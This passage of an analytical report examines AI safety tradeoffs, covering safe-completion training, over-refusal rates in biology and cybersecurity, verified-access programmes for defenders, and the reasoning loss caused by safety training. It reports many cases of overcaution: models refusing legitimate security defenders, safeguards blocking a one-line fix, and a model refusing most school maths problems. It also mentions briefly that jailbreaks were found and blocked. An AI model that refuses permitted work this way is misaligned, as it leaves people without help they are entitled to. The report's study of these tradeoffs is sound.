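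The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, judged whether each answer was safe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on the other two groups. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

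Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five people judged each pair, without knowing which model wrote which answer and without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Answers judged more helpful than the other model's |
|---|---:|---:|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
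| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The other helpfulness comparisons were ties. Reviewers also judged a third fewer answers to be clearly unsafe in the controlled pair, and half as many for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3.

OpenAI ran a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological risks, where the danger often depends on how detailed the answer is. The controlled models were equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training scored about 0.5 points higher on helpfulness. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

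Such percentages can mislead, because a model can lower its share of serious failures by adding minor ones. If its unsafe answers rise from 10 to 20 and 4 are serious each time, the share falls from 40% to 20% with no gain in safety. But GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall than o3, so it must have given at least 65% fewer serious ones. It is unclear how much of that drop came from safe-completion training.

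### Why the helpfulness gains are hard to interpret

The automated helpfulness scores cover only safe answers. This avoids giving a model credit for assisting with a crime, but it can also hide a loss to honest users. Suppose a model receives 100 dual-use requests. It answers 60 in full, rated 4 each, and refuses 40, rated 1 each. The grader considers 20 of the full answers unsafe and excludes them, so the average is 2.5. A new model gives those 20 users partial answers, rated 3 each, and treats everyone else the same. Its average is 2.6, so it appears more helpful, although nobody got a better answer and 20 people got a less detailed one. With every answer included, the average drops from 2.8 to 2.6, and the honest people among those 20 bear the loss.

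OpenAI's own example in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* is similar. GPT-5 withholds the specifications that o3 provided for the firing circuit. It points to fire-safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment, and offers to draft a checklist or a circuit template without numbers. A licensed professional who wanted the figures gets less from GPT-5 than from o3. In its reasoning, GPT-5 even concludes that it must "refuse politely". For this request, the main changes are a stricter threshold and a more useful refusal.

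The human comparison is the best evidence for OpenAI's claim because reviewers compared the two models on every prompt, which avoids the problem of excluded answers. But it combines benign, dual-use and malicious prompts, and a model can win many comparisons on the malicious ones just by refusing more gracefully.

The automated scale has the same effect. It gives a bare refusal a 1, a response that educates the user about safety a 2, and one that offers useful alternatives a 3. A model can therefore gain up to two points on a request it still refuses. Much of the large gain on malicious prompts came from changes such as added safety warnings and suggested alternatives. Users may well appreciate these changes, but they don't reduce over-refusal, and OpenAI did not report how often the controlled models refused harmless requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later method that adjusts a model's activations,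 is designed to make responses more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

It is also unclear how much the new reward contributed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* does not specify whether the controlled model with refusal training learned the old policy on illicit behaviour or the new one. If it learned the old one, it was trained to refuse some requests that the new policy allows, and part of the difference in helpfulness comes from the change of policy. Even if both models learned the same policy, they were fine-tuned on different examples and had different rewards in reinforcement learning. A third version with the new policy and the three kinds of response, but the old reward, would help separate these effects.

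On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the controlled model with safe-completion training was slightly less safe than the one with refusal training. The paper suggests that the additional failures were probably less severe, which is plausible because the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were generally less severe. A model that tries to give someone with bad intentions some help will sometimes give too much, which can't happen if it refuses outright.

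### Later models

OpenAI used safe-completion training in all its GPT-5 models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the faster model in ChatGPT was significantly safer than GPT-4o on requests for illicit advice, which the company credits to the new method. It was significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's researchers judged the violations involving sexual content to be of low severity. These tests do not measure over-refusal.

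*DUAL-Bench* (2025), an outside test of models that take both images and text, found few safe completions. The GPT-5 models produced them most often, but in only 7.9% of cases on average. The smallest, GPT-5-Nano, reached 12.9% but was the least consistent when the researchers slightly altered the inputs. The larger models still mostly complied or refused. Training that works on text may carry over poorly to images, so these findings don't contradict OpenAI's results on text.

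Over-refusal remained a problem in text as well. In its March 2026 announcement of *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, OpenAI acknowledged feedback that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it should have been able to answer safely. The new model was meant to refuse such questions less often, but in OpenAI's tests it did worse than its predecessor on disallowed sexual content and self-harm. A more lenient threshold would produce this pattern, though OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the model with real users.

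OpenAI has published both error rates for biology. The table combines figures from its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The d' values are new calculations, and they are approximate because they use the severe requests and count every safe response as a refusal.

| Model | Unsafe answers to severe requests | Unsafe answers to dual-use requests | Harmless requests refused | d' |
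|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 3.9% | 4.5% | 30.4% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 3.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 4.9 |

GPT-5.4 gave far fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless requests. Its d' was the same, so OpenAI had in effect only made the threshold stricter. By GPT-5.6 Sol, needless refusals had fallen to 1.1%, while unsafe answers to severe requests had risen to 5.7%. A more lenient threshold explains little of the fall in needless refusals, because at GPT-5.4's d', accepting 5.7% unsafe answers would have reduced them only to about 24%.

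OpenAI had adopted safe-completion training before it released any of these models. GPT-5.4 still refused nearly a third of the harmless biology requests, so the binary choice between complying and refusing can't have been the only cause of over-refusal. Later models improved for other reasons. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training data on the kinds of request that earlier models had refused too often or too rarely.

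GPT-6 Astra gave much safer answers than GPT-5.6 Sol but refused slightly more harmless requests. The difference in refusals may be due to chance. Sol, Astra and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models each refused either 1.1% or 2.2% of harmless requests, which would fit a test of about 90 such requests in which Astra refused one more than Sol.

The results were less favourable when an outside biosecurity organization, SecureBio, tested the same two models together with the filters that OpenAI places around them. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but allowed only 95.3% of benign requests, compared with 99% for Sol. These figures imply a d' of about 2.6 for Astra and 2.7 for Sol. On this test, OpenAI had made its system stricter without making it better at distinguishing requests it should refuse from benign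 ones.

The disagreement has several possible explanations. OpenAI tested the models without the filters, and some of its test requests came from the same kinds of source as its training data, so those requests may have been closer to what the models were trained on. SecureBio also counts any response that doesn't substantively answer the question as a refusal, which can include a vague safe completion that an honest user would have found somewhat useful.

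OpenAI claims that all its GPT-6 models handle harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and also help more with legitimate ones. The company's biology results are a small exception. OpenAI also cautions that GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model, may owe some of its high jailbreak resistance scores to a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

On a fixed set of jailbreak attacks related to high-risk biology, Astra refused to give unsafe help 97.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had designed the attacks to work on earlier models. OpenAI attributes the gain to training against automated attackers. Half of the attacks came from an attacker it had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognize familiar attacks.

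A single score from these system cards can be misleading. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The test prompts are also deliberately difficult, so error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. When OpenAI simulated normal ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol produced about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5. The largest increase was in sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07%.

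Cybersecurity is the clearest example of safeguards hindering legitimate users. OpenAI reports that the safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those around previous models, and acknowledges that they can get in the way of benign users. The UK government's AI Security Institute still found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects to find similar ones.

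OpenAI tested how often its model Astra completes defensive security tasks, including building a working demonstration that a software flaw is exploitable. Security teams use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard access and 92% with a special access level for vetted defenders. A safe partial answer does not remove the conflict here, because a general explanation is of little use to a defender who needs a working demonstration, and a working demonstration could also help an attacker.

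## Dual-use requests and the limits of better judgment

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of a request that either a defender or an attacker could send. It asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in a common web tool. With its default safeguards, GPT-5.5 either blocks the request or offers a partial answer, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. When a verified defender sends the same prompt, the same model writes the demonstration. The answer changes only because OpenAI knows more about who sent the prompt.

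### A thousand identical requests

Suppose 980 defenders and 20 attackers send this prompt, and only a working demonstration would be useful to any of them. A model that decides from the text alone must help everyone, refuse everyone or choose at random. If it helps 90% at random, it will help 882 defenders and 18 attackers on average. A more capable model can't separate the two groups any better, because they send the same text.

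Now suppose that 90% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers hold a credential, such as proof that they work for a security team. A rule that helps only credential holders also reaches 882 defenders, but just one attacker. In signal detection terms, d' rises from 0 to 2.9. The extra information moved the frontier without any improvement in judgment, since checking a credential requires hardly any judgment.

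The best policy also depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose refusing one defender does one unit of harm and helping one attacker does 100. A developer who sees only the text should then refuse everyone, because helping the 20 attackers would do 2,000 units of harm, which outweighs the benefit to the 980 defenders. With the credential, the developer can help 882 defenders while causing 100 units of harm, and refuse everyone else.

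### Refusals that better judgment could prevent

Models also refuse defenders whose purpose is fairly clear from the text. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, so every refusal denied help to a legitimate user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%. The paper counts deflections and vague answers as refusals, but *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals only, so it is unclear how many defenders got a vague answer.

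The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system harder to break into), 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, and none about reading logs. Attackers rarely need help securing someone else's system, so most of the hardening refusals were probably avoidable. Malware analysis is more ambiguous, because an explanation of how malicious software works can help someone write it.

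Vocabulary seemed to matter. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. But these words can't explain most of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained them, and that those prompts accounted for about 36 of the 291 refusals. If the models had refused those prompts at the same rate as the others, there would have been only about 23 fewer refusals.

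Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models had refused. They measured how often each classifier ranked a refused prompt above an answered one, which would happen half the time by chance. A classifier that used only attack-related words and claims of authorization did so 57% of the time. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a prompt's meaning, did so 83% of the time. The researchers conclude that models react to how close a request is in meaning to harmful content. However, this doesn't show whether the refusals come from a deficit in the models or from real ambiguity in the requests, because requests that both attackers and defenders send would also be close in meaning to harmful ones.

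Saying "I'm on the blue team", the competition's term for defenders, didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of prompts with such a claim and 11.6% of those without one. When the researchers rewrote the refused prompts to remove the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since a model that refuses a prompt once may answer the same prompt on a second try. The highest rate in the study, 50% for prompts with both a claim of authorization and an attack-related word, comes from only about ten prompts.

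It may be reasonable for a model to distrust claims of authorization, because anyone can type them. If attackers make such claims more often than defenders do, a claim is evidence of an attack. Campbell recommends that developers treat authorization as a signal from the system instead of as text in a prompt.

The study included no requests from attackers, so it can't show how well the models told the two groups apart. Experts who read each prompt without knowing its source could estimate how many of the refusals were avoidable.

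The three models date from 2024, but security workers have similar complaints about newer ones. Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026 with safeguards that block dual-use security work. According to ifeng's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), a Chinese news report, one researcher said Fable would not even read a blog post for her. Another, Matt Suiche, said asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards, although he found strict limits understandable at such an early stage. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer says Claude found a flaw in his product, but the safeguards then stopped it from making a one-line fix.

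These anecdotes can't show how often such blocks happen. But Anthropic says people don't need special access to review code or patch known issues, so by its own standard, blocking a simple fix is a mistake that better judgment could prevent.

### Removing attack skills from the model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't check who is asking. Refusal training offers limited protection because users can remove it, and some open models barely refuse in the first place. In joint tests by British and American government institutes, Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

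For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained on the uncut data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

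Removing the material makes the model weaker for everyone. In the example, all 980 defenders and 20 attackers would get less capable help, and defenders could not get the missing skill back by proving who they are. This would probably hurt penetration testers, who try to break into systems with the owner's permission, and security teams that rely on working demonstrations. Moonshot's test covers only exploitation, so its score doesn't measure whether the model also became worse at analysing malware or writing patches.

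The cut also left most of the skill in place. The released model still solved far more tasks than Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with much more training after the initial phase, which improved its coding and many other abilities. Much of the rise in hacking ability probably came from those general gains. If so, a developer could remove the rest of the skill only by making the model worse at programming.

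An attacker could also choose DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do. The version without the cuts would have beaten DeepSeek's model by 4.8 points, so on this test the cuts achieved that aim.

### Verifying who is asking

Companies that run models on their own servers can ask users to prove who they are. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from an attacker or a defender, and that the company's restrictions had created friction for people acting in good faith. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company expanded in October 2026, works similarly.

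| Access level | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development |
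| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

Individuals who apply to OpenAI must be at least 18, pay for a plan, verify their identity and secure their account with a physical security key. Anthropic asks individuals for government photo identification and sometimes a live selfie. It aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It reviews each Specialized Access application with the US government.

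Approval doesn't remove every restriction. Anthropic bans extortion and denial-of-service attacks at every level and warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work. OpenAI reduces refusals in its strongest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, only for organizations with Red access. An independent researcher with Blue access has to use these models with standard safeguards or switch to an older model.

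The programmes have grown quickly. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic was then giving only about 40 organizations access to its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

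The clearest published result is that Astra succeeds far more often on defensive tasks with special access. This measures what approved defenders gain, but not how many defenders fail to get approval or how many attackers succeed. The companies' descriptions of their programmes give neither number, so nobody can yet replace the 90% and 5% in the example with real figures.

Anthropic has also tried giving users the results of a model's work without letting them direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers can have the model scan code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't ask it for an exploit. This requires less trust in each user and helps defenders who need a patch, but not those who need a working demonstration. A list of flaws could also still help an attacker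 who gets someone else's code scanned.

### Privacy, fairness and leaked credentials

Collecting the extra information needed to tell defenders from attackers reduces users' privacy. A test that counted only how many defenders and attackers got help would miss this loss. techtipsy objects to handing over a passport that might leak, and to letting Anthropic keep data that may contain trade secrets. Anthropic requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse. Organizations already exempt from this requirement for its most capable models can keep their exemption for internal work, but an individual engineer is unlikely to have one.

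Verification can also treat honest people unfairly. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company also removed some Blue users' access after a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an organization's legal environment among the reasons for denying access, along with work mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria may track the risk of misuse across a group, but an honest applicant can do little about them.

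Introducing a credential can even leave some defenders worse off. Suppose helping one attacker is only as bad as refusing 20 defenders. A developer who sees only the text should then help everyone, because the benefit of helping 980 defenders (980 units) exceeds the harm of helping 20 attackers (400 units). Once credentials exist, the people without one are 98 defenders and 19 attackers. Attackers make up 16% of these people, up from 2% of all requesters, and the harm of helping them (380 units) exceeds the benefit of helping the defenders (98 units). The developer should therefore refuse everyone without a credential, and 98 defenders lose help they would otherwise have received.

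Delays also matter, because a team under attack can't wait two days for access and so has to apply before it knows it will need the help. In *The safety penalty*, an article from Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models hamper incident response while attackers work without such limits.

Stolen or borrowed credentials would weaken the system further. If 25% of the 20 attackers had a credential, the rule would help five of them instead of one. If helping one attacker is still as bad as refusing 100 defenders, helping credential holders would remain worthwhile until about nine of the attackers had one. But this calculation counts one request per person, and a thief with a single account could send thousands.

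Both companies try to limit this risk. OpenAI forbids customers from sharing credentials, requires them to report suspected misuse immediately and makes them liable for claims arising from violations. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their access keys for automated use at least every seven days, and will ban long-lived keys from 15 December 2026. Stricter security can also lock out honest users. Someone who loses every sign-in method for an individual OpenAI account has to wait 48 hours to recover it, and may lose it permanently without a recovery key. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

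Attackers can also avoid the checks by using open models, as techtipsy points out. Some defenders use them too, and Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) describes security researchers who have left restricted American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. Verification still denies attackers the strongest tools, since Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks and Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. As that gap narrows, a company prevents less harm by refusing an attacker, and it becomes harder to justify refusing defenders who can't prove who they are.

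## Safety training and the loss of reasoning ability

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at cyberattacks on purpose. Safety training can also weaken abilities that developers want to keep, such as mathematics and programming. Researchers call capability lost through alignment training the alignment tax or, for reasoning models, also the safety tax.

### The early history of the alignment tax

In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models lose ability when a prompt asks them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, summarizes their finding as little loss for large models, although the loss on one language test did not depend on size. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models with human feedback and found that scores fell on some public language tests. They avoided much of this loss by mixing pretraining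 updates into the reinforcement learning.

In the same year, Bai and colleagues found that the effect of alignment training depended on model size. Their small models did worse on a wide range of tests after the training. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on zero-shot tests, which give only the question, and as well as before on few-shot tests, which add some worked examples. The gain may come mostly from following instructions better. A bare question often isn't enough to get the right kind of response from a model that has only been pretrained. Worked examples make the expected response clear, and alignment training gave no advantage on tests that included them.

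Bai and colleagues expected larger models to lose less ability because they are less prone to forget old skills when learning new ones. They warned that safety research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. But their models did not write out long reasoning, and their tests mostly covered knowledge and common sense.

### Refusal training in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers train a model to reason and then train it to refuse harmful requests. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from an ordinary Qwen chat model, and fine-tuned all its weights in five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They trained one version on DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful request with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, and another on SafeChain, where the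 reasoning is long. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics tests and one science test, and the share of 1,000 harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

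Training on DirectRefusal removed almost all harmful answers but made the model worse at reasoning than the chat model was before reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left about half of the harmful answers.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when developers train in this order. But in their own tests of LIMO-32B, another reasoning model, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. This result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, because a tradeoff would have made the model safer in exchange for the lost accuracy.

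It is also unclear which ability the models lost. In DirectRefusal training, a model sees the same brief thought a thousand times, so it may also learn to stop thinking early on mathematics problems. It may even refuse them, like the Llama 3 model from an earlier section that refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems after safety training. Either behavior would lower accuracy, even if the model could still solve the problems. Training the model on equally short examples unrelated to safety would be a useful control.

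*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports an experiment outside safety that shows how much the format of an answer can matter. Yuan trained a model with 4 billion parameters on pairs of answers about company filings, most of which favoured long analytical answers over cut-down ones. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting details from a filing, by 3.5 points at writing commands for a software tool and by 30 points at choosing one of five labels. The bare label was the format least like the long answers the model had learned to prefer, but three tasks are too few to show that this caused the larger drop.

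The grading method can also create an apparent loss. At one stage of Yuan's training, accuracy on the extraction task was 62% when answers had to match exactly, but 99% when the grader treated "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer.

### Needlessly broad weight changes

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for the safety tax in reasoning models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* that ordinary fine-tuning changes far more of the model than refusal requires.

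Fine-tuning adds a matrix of changes to each weight matrix W that it alters. The rank of the added matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. In the simplest case, rank 1, it is a column of numbers b multiplied by a row of numbers a:

W′ = W + ba.

If b = (1, 2) and a = (3, 4), the added matrix has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), which are both multiples of a. For an input x, the layer's output changes by (x · b)a. The change is always along the line of a, and its size depends on x · b, the input's score along b. If the score is 0, the update doesn't affect the output. In a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, a rank-1 update has 10,000 adjustable numbers, while full fine-tuning can change all 25 million. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common method that limits updates to a small rank. Its inventors designed it to reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning.

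When Xue and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on DirectRefusal, the changes in most layers had an effective rank of about 40 to 100. Earlier experiments had suggested that refusal depends on one or a few directions. If so, most of these changes do nothing for safety and may disturb weights that the model needs for reasoning.

To test this, they trained three distilled DeepSeek models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the same refusals, once with full fine-tuning and once with rank-1 updates. They saved a copy of each model after each pass through the data and plotted each copy's safety against its reasoning ability to show the range of outcomes for each method. The rank-1 versions became about as safe as the fully fine-tuned ones and kept most of their accuracy in mathematics, science and programming. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a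 little on programming, and the smallest model improved. Higher ranks gave no better balance between safety and reasoning.

Only the method changed, not the goals or the examples, so this is good evidence that the interference is avoidable. The comparison slightly favours LoRA, which had more chances to produce a good model because it had ten saved copies and full fine-tuning had five. More importantly, Xue and Mirzasoleiman treated jailbreaks as out of scope and did not measure over-refusal. A rank-1 update may be enough to make a model refuse plainly harmful requests without making it good at recognizing disguised ones.

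They also offer a theory of when LoRA should work, based on a simplified linear model that learns a new task after an old one. Full fine-tuning wipes out the old ability. With LoRA, the error on the old task is at most about

E · (excess rank) / D,

where E is the size of the error if the ability were lost entirely, D is roughly the number of dimensions over which the ability is spread, and the excess rank is how far the rank of the update exceeds what the new task needs. With an excess of 1, the model loses at most 1% of the old ability if D = 100, but up to 50% if D = 2. Reasoning is complex and so probably has a high D.

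The proof assumes that the two tasks rely on perpendicular parts of the input. It explains how a method can do damage even when two goals don't conflict, but it can't show that safety and reasoning don't conflict.

The theory predicts that LoRA will work less well when the old ability is simpler. Consistent with this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA did not balance safety and usefulness well in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model they tested on simpler language tasks. But this model was much smaller than the reasoning models, which could also explain the difference.

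### Unfamiliar training text

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to the training text instead. Safety datasets usually contain reasoning and answers written by a different model or by people. Xie and colleagues suspected that a model loses reasoning ability when it learns to imitate text unlike its own. Huang and colleagues had made a similar conjecture after training on SafeChain, whose text came from a DeepSeek model, lowered a related DeepSeek model's accuracy by only 1 point.

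The remedy is to have the model rewrite the training examples in its own words before it learns from them. When a rewrite was too long or commented on the task, Xie and colleagues used the original text instead. They tested this with s1.1-7B on three datasets, using the same training settings for the original and rewritten text. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests.

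| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the safety examples prevented about three quarters of the loss in reasoning ability with DirectRefusal, but only a fifth with STAR-1. As Xie and colleagues added more of the original safety examples, the trained model differed more from the original model and reasoned worse. As they replaced a larger share of the examples with rewritten ones, both effects reversed.

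The effect of the dose supports their explanation, but rewriting makes the text more varied as well as more familiar. It replaces the single fixed thought in DirectRefusal with many different ones, so the model is no longer trained repeatedly on the same short reasoning. If a different model did the rewriting, the text would be equally varied but less familiar, which would show how much familiarity matters.

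Rewriting prevented only part of the loss in reasoning accuracy, which remained 9 to 16 points below its starting level. With DirectRefusal, rewriting also lowered the share of safe responses to a set of jailbreaks from 98.8% to 91.2%, which means about seven times as many unsafe responses.

The reasoning scores may be misleading because each model had at most 5,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the original chat model scored 57.4%, while the reasoning model built from it scored 28.7% before any safety training. The reasoning model may often have run out of tokens, in which case the average score partly reflects how briefly a model reasons.

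Xie and colleagues also found that as few as 10 examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. They suggest that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. If so, much of the usual training may do more damage without adding much safety.

The two explanations are compatible. A model usually has to change its weights more to imitate text it finds improbable, so unfamiliar text could be why the changes are so broad. Researchers could test this by combining rank-1 updates with rewritten text. If both remedies prevent the same damage, the combination should do little better than either alone.

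The choice of data also matters when models learn from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) expected a pair to do more damage the more strongly the model already favoured either answer, and they grouped pairs by this expected risk. Training on the lowest-risk group lowered general ability by 0.08 points, and the next three groups lowered it by 0.37, 0.52 and 0.84 points. Agreement with human preferences rose by 3.3 to 4.0 points in each of these four groups, with no steady trend. The pairs covered human preferences in general, so the results don't show that refusal training has the same effect.

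### Removing harmful parts of an update

A third approach corrects each training step as it happens. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute gradients on small samples of general tasks to find the directions in which changing the weights would affect general ability, then remove those directions from every safety update. For example, if general ability depends on the first of two weights and the safety update is (−3, 4), the model receives only (0, 4).

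This raised the average gain across safety, knowledge, helpfulness and robustness tests from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Because these figures combine all the tests, they don't show how much of the improvement was in general ability. The researchers say that such interference is one of several sources of the alignment tax.

Avoiding conflicts between gradients doesn't always prevent damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines the reverse problem, in which harmless fine-tuning makes a model less safe. In one setting, attacks succeeded 83% of the time after fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples, and 54% when the researchers chose the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The success rate stayed above 52% in every setting, so much of the damage had some other cause.

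*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar correction in reinforcement learning. It trains a model on safety and reasoning tasks together, and changes the safety update only when that update would make reasoning worse. In a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, average safety rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average on mathematics, programming and knowledge tests fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. In the 14-billion-parameter version, the average on those same tests rose from 73.4% to 73.8%.

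The paper claims to eliminate the safety tax, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The published percentages fit a test of 166 problems, so the model solved about ten fewer, which could be due to chance. Removing the correction lowered the model's score by only 2.5 points on one mathematics test and 1.2 points on LiveCodeBench.

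Even standard reinforcement learning with a simple reward for safe responses lowered the general average of the 7-billion-parameter model by only 3 to 4 points. This fits Xie and colleagues' explanation, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own responses. But the studies used different models and tests, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

SAVeR² also had a drawback that showed up elsewhere. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model responded to harmful requests and to harmless ones that look harmful. The d' values are new calculations that count every safe response to a harmful request as a refusal.

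| Version | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | d' |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before safety training | 51.7% | 4.7% | 1.7 |
| SAVeR² | 99.0% | 47.7% | 2.4 |
| SAVeR² with harmless requests added to the training | 96.1% | 22.3% | 2.5 |

The model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but also much stricter. Adding harmless requests to the training halved the needless refusals, but they were still almost five times as common as before safety training. The good reasoning scores appear to come from the version that refused 47.7% of harmless requests, since the safety scores reported with them are identical to that version's.

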